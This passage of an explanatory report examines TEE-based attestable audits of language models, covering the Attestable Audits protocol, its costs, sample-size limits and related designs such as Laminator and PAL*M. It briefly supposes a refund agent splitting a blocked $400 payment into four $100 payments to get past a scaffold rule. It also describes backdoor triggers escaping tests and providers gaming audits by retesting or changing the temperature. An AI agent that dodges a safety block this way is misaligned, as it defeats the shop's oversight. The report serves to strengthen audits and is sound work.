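5. Later, another TEE downloads these records and includes them in its own attestation. When the provider loads a model, this TEE hashes it and terminates if the hash differs from the recorded one.
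6. A user sends an encrypted prompt. The TEE returns the reply with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

Users can also use the record in step 6 as evidence against the provider. A user who gets a harmful reply can show a regulator that an audited model produced it, which means the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also imagine the operator of a self-driving car using such records in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had been audited.

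"Attestable Audits" describes the record in step 4 of its protocol as binding the result, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, someone relaying the result could change it from 50% to 90% and the signature would still verify. This looks like an oversight, and adding the result to the signed data would fix it.

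The other weak point is a design choice that the provider may test the quantized copy and then serve the original, because the record from step 1 connects the two. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but the user would receive the original model's hash next to a score measured only on the copy.

### What the prototype scored and cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and used it to run Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, quantized to 4 bits to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, articles to summarize from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat. They also ran the 4-bit model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and the 16-bit model on a GPU.

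| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

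The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, so each token cost 2.2 times as much as on the same number of cores without an enclave. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the four-core machine without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support confidential computing.

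The MMLU scores also depend on how unreadable replies are scored. The enclave's score is 51.4% when replies in which the software couldn't read an answer are counted as wrong. Leaving those replies out raises the score to 57.4%, so roughly one in ten was unreadable. The signed record includes a hash of the test code, which fixes the scoring rule, but a customer who isn't allowed to see the code can't tell which rule was used.

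### How much 500 prompts can show

The 4-bit model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in the three setups, or 257, 263 and 243 right answers out of 500. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.514 × 0.486 / 500) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

The enclave's result is therefore consistent with a true accuracy from about 47% to 56%, a range that includes the other two scores. The largest gap among the three is 4 points, and two independent runs of this size can easily differ by up to about 6 points by chance. So these figures are not evidence that the enclave changed the model's quality or that extra cores made it worse. The GPU's 7.5-point lead over the enclave is harder to explain by chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the GPU run's higher precision and different context size.

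This calculation treats each run as a new sample of questions. If all three runs used the same 500 questions, their scores should agree more closely, because a hard question is hard in every run. Chance could then plausibly produce a gap of 20 right answers only if about 100 or more questions had switched between right and wrong. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to the random choice of tokens, but their settings include a fixed seed, which should have produced the same random draws each time. Rounding differences between the machines might have contributed, as they did in the temperature-zero test.

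If a regulator had set the pass mark at 50%, the same weights would have passed in two setups and failed in the third. A signature would prove that each score was genuine, but it would not make the score more precise.

The shop mainly cares about rare failures, which are harder to measure. Suppose the refund agent gets through 500 test claims without a bad refund. If its true rate of bad refunds is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when:

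p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

So a clean test can't rule out a rate near 0.6%. A shop with 1,000 claims a day could still be making six bad refunds a day, worth $2,400 if each is for a $400 lamp. Roughly, n clean trials can't rule out a rate of about 3/n. The next table applies this approximation to larger tests, assuming 200 tokens per claim and the prototype's speeds and prices on one machine.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Bad refunds at 1,000 claims a day | In the enclave | On the GPU |
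|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 a day | 15 hours, $5.80 | 8 minutes, $0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | about 4 a week | 6 days, $58 | 83 minutes, $1.20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days | 38 days, $348 | 8 hours, $7.20 |

The money is a minor obstacle, and the shop could save time by using several machines. Writing 30,000 realistic and independent claims would be harder. If the 500 trials consisted of 50 situations with ten wordings each, and the agent treated those wordings alike, the test would amount to about 50 trials and would not rule out a rate near 6%.

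The judge can also miss failures. If the shop's judge caught only 54% of bad refunds, as Llama Guard 3 did with unsafe items, the true rate of bad refunds could still be about 1.1% even if the judge flagged none of the 500 claims in a test.

A provider can also repeat the test until it gets a good result. An agent that makes a bad refund in 0.5% of claims has about an 8% chance of handling 500 claims without one, but a 57% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. The published protocol doesn't limit the number of attempts, and the operator of the host machine can stop an enclave before it publishes anything. An auditor could prevent this by registering each test before it starts and counting a missing result as a failure.

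### What the signed score leaves out

The benchmarks tested a model, not the refund agent the shop is deploying. The table shows which parts of that agent the protocol's two main records would cover.

| Part of the agent | Record of the test | Record of a later reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Only the test's own prompt, through the test code | Yes, if the scaffold sends it with the customer's message |
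| Tools | Only if the test code simulates them | No, though tool results may appear in the prompt |
| Memory | Only if the test code supplies some | Only notes that the scaffold adds to the prompt |
| Sampling settings | Only if the test code or the measured software image fixes them | Only if the measured software image fixes them |

In the prototype, each benchmark had its own system prompt. The XSum prompt, for instance, told the model to act as a professional summarizer. None of the prompts mentioned refunds, so the scores are little evidence of how the model follows the shop's $100 rule.

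The sampling settings differed too. The prototype used temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3, and the signed list for a later reply doesn't include temperature. Unless the software image fixes the temperature, the shop could test its agent at 0.3, where it almost never pays the $400 in the lamp case, and then serve it at 1, where it sometimes pays it.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each user session runs in a new enclave with cleared memory and no permanent storage, so nothing carries over inside it from earlier conversations. That works for a chatbot, but an OpenClaw agent's notes would still reach the model through the prompt. The record of a reply would contain the note about broken lamps, which would help an investigator. But the score next to it would date from before the agent wrote the note.

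The shop could close most of these gaps by packaging the system prompt, scaffold, tool definitions, sampling settings and starting memory, then hashing the package. The test code would run this package with simulated customers and a simulated order lookup. The serving TEE would then refuse to run a package with a different hash, just as it refuses a different model. Memory written after the test would remain outside the hash, and the test result would not show how the agent behaves in situations the test left out, such as a backdoor's trigger or a claim the model doesn't recognize as a test.

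A customer also has to trust the choice of test. In the protocol, the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and data and may keep them secret, which stops providers from training on the questions. An outsider then sees only a hash of them, and can't tell from the hash or the signature whether the test was trivially easy.

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each checker choose which one to trust, but a single broken TEE could then leak the weights or the questions. A user might also extract information about the model through prompts. The published version leaves out protection against replayed messages, which a real deployment would need.

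### Laminator and a version for GPUs

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) similarly ties hashes to a test result. An Intel enclave signs the hash of a model, the hash of a test set and the resulting accuracy together. A second attestation binds a single output to its input and model. *Laminator* chains the two because proof of which model produced an output is useful only if the checker knows how good that model is. It also relies on a trusted organization to certify that the test data is suitable, which no enclave can determine. The models tested were small classifiers, the largest with under 15 million parameters.

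*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to language models on a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its test record contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and score, along with the GPU's attestation. Both designs include the score in the signed data, so neither has the gap in the Attestable Audits pseudocode.

Attestable Audits also covers test data that stays on an untrusted disk. The system hashes each question when it is used, because if it hashed them all at the start, someone who controlled the disk could then swap hard questions for easy ones before the model read them. Each hash includes the question's position in the dataset, and the system multiplies the hashes together. The product is the same in any order, so the software can read the questions randomly, but replacing a question changes the product.

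In the Attestable Audits tests of models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, measurement and attestation took between 0.1% and 11% of the total time. An MMLU run on Llama 3.1 8B took 7.93 minutes with these steps and 7.73 without them when the questions were in memory, and 8.78 minutes with them and 7.80 without when the questions were on disk. The comparison runs also used the confidential virtual machine, so these figures leave out any time the machine itself adds. They still suggest that the prototype's high price came mostly from running on ordinary processors, and much less from signing the result.

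Proving where a single reply came from caused a proportionally larger slowdown, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, because the system had to hash 15 gigabytes of weights first. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the weights only once, so the total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. The session record also includes a hash of the conversation so far, which would let an auditor check what the customer had already told the refund agent. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't list a deployed system prompt or an agent's tools as separate items in their record of a test.

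### Proving that the tested model is the one in service

Participants at a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI, hosted by the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such proofs as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Without them, an outside evaluator can't tell whether the developer has modified the model since the test. Developers also have a reason to want these proofs, which would reveal tampering by an insider.

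According to the workshop report, however, the largest models' weights can take up several terabytes of memory, and current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for running them at scale. FlashProve is too slow for routine use, so for now the link between a test and a running model is easiest to prove for small models.

### When a change should void an old result

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the exact system tested. But if every change voided the result, the shop would have to retest constantly, so it needs a way to tell which changes matter.

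Let U be the highest rate of bad refunds that the old test left plausible, and let q be the share of claims in which a change could affect what the agent does. In the other claims the agent behaves as before. Even if the agent made a bad refund in every affected claim, the new rate could be at most:

U + q

The shop can keep the old result as long as this sum stays below the highest rate it will accept. Suppose that limit is 1%, and the agent made no bad refunds in its 500 trials, so U is 0.6%. The developer then adds instructions about pianos, which the scaffold inserts only when an order includes a piano. If piano orders make up 0.1% of claims, the new rate is at most 0.7%, and the old result still holds for claims as a whole, though it shows nothing about piano claims in particular.

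If the developer puts the same instructions in the system prompt for every claim, q is 100% and the formula is no help. The new lines may well be harmless, but the old test can't show that. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code had seemed harmless at first too. The same reasoning gives an answer for other changes:

| Change | Does the weights-and-prompt hash change? | What happens to the old result? |
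|---|---|---|
| Someone re-saves the same weights in different files | Yes, if it covers the files | It stands if the tensors match |
| The host switches to a 4-bit copy | Yes | The shop repeats the test |
| The developer edits the system prompt | Yes | The shop repeats the test, unless the model receives the same text |
| The operator raises the temperature | No | The shop repeats the test |
| The agent gets a new tool | Only if the prompt lists the tools | The shop repeats the test, unless few claims could involve the tool |
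| The agent adds a note to its memory | No | It stands if the note can reach only a small share of claims |

A new safety rule can also need a test. For example, a scaffold might start blocking payments above $100. If it ends the case when it blocks a payment, the rule can only reduce the number of bad payments. If it instead returns an error and lets the agent continue, the agent might split a $400 payment into four payments of $100.

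An agent's failure rate can change when its customers change, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent makes bad refunds in 0.2% of ordinary claims and 10% of claims from skilled fraudsters. If fraudsters send 1% of the claims, the overall rate is 0.3%. If their share rises to 5%, the overall rate rises to 0.7%. The shop could calculate the new rate without another test if it had separate results for each group, but the Attestable Audits protocol publishes only one overall result. An auditor could fix this by having the test code report the number of trials and failures for each type of claim.

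Sometimes the only change is in what people know, as when an auditor finds a mistake in the scoring code or a researcher discovers the trigger of a backdoor in the model. Sadeghi and Stüble noted in 2004 that a newly discovered bug could undermine a certified property. The third party then has to revoke the certificate, and checkers need a way to find out. Giving every certificate a short lifetime is simpler, but Sadeghi and Stüble called that solution unsatisfying. If the shop's certificate lasted 30 days and someone published the trigger on the second day, the agent could keep presenting a valid certificate for four more weeks.
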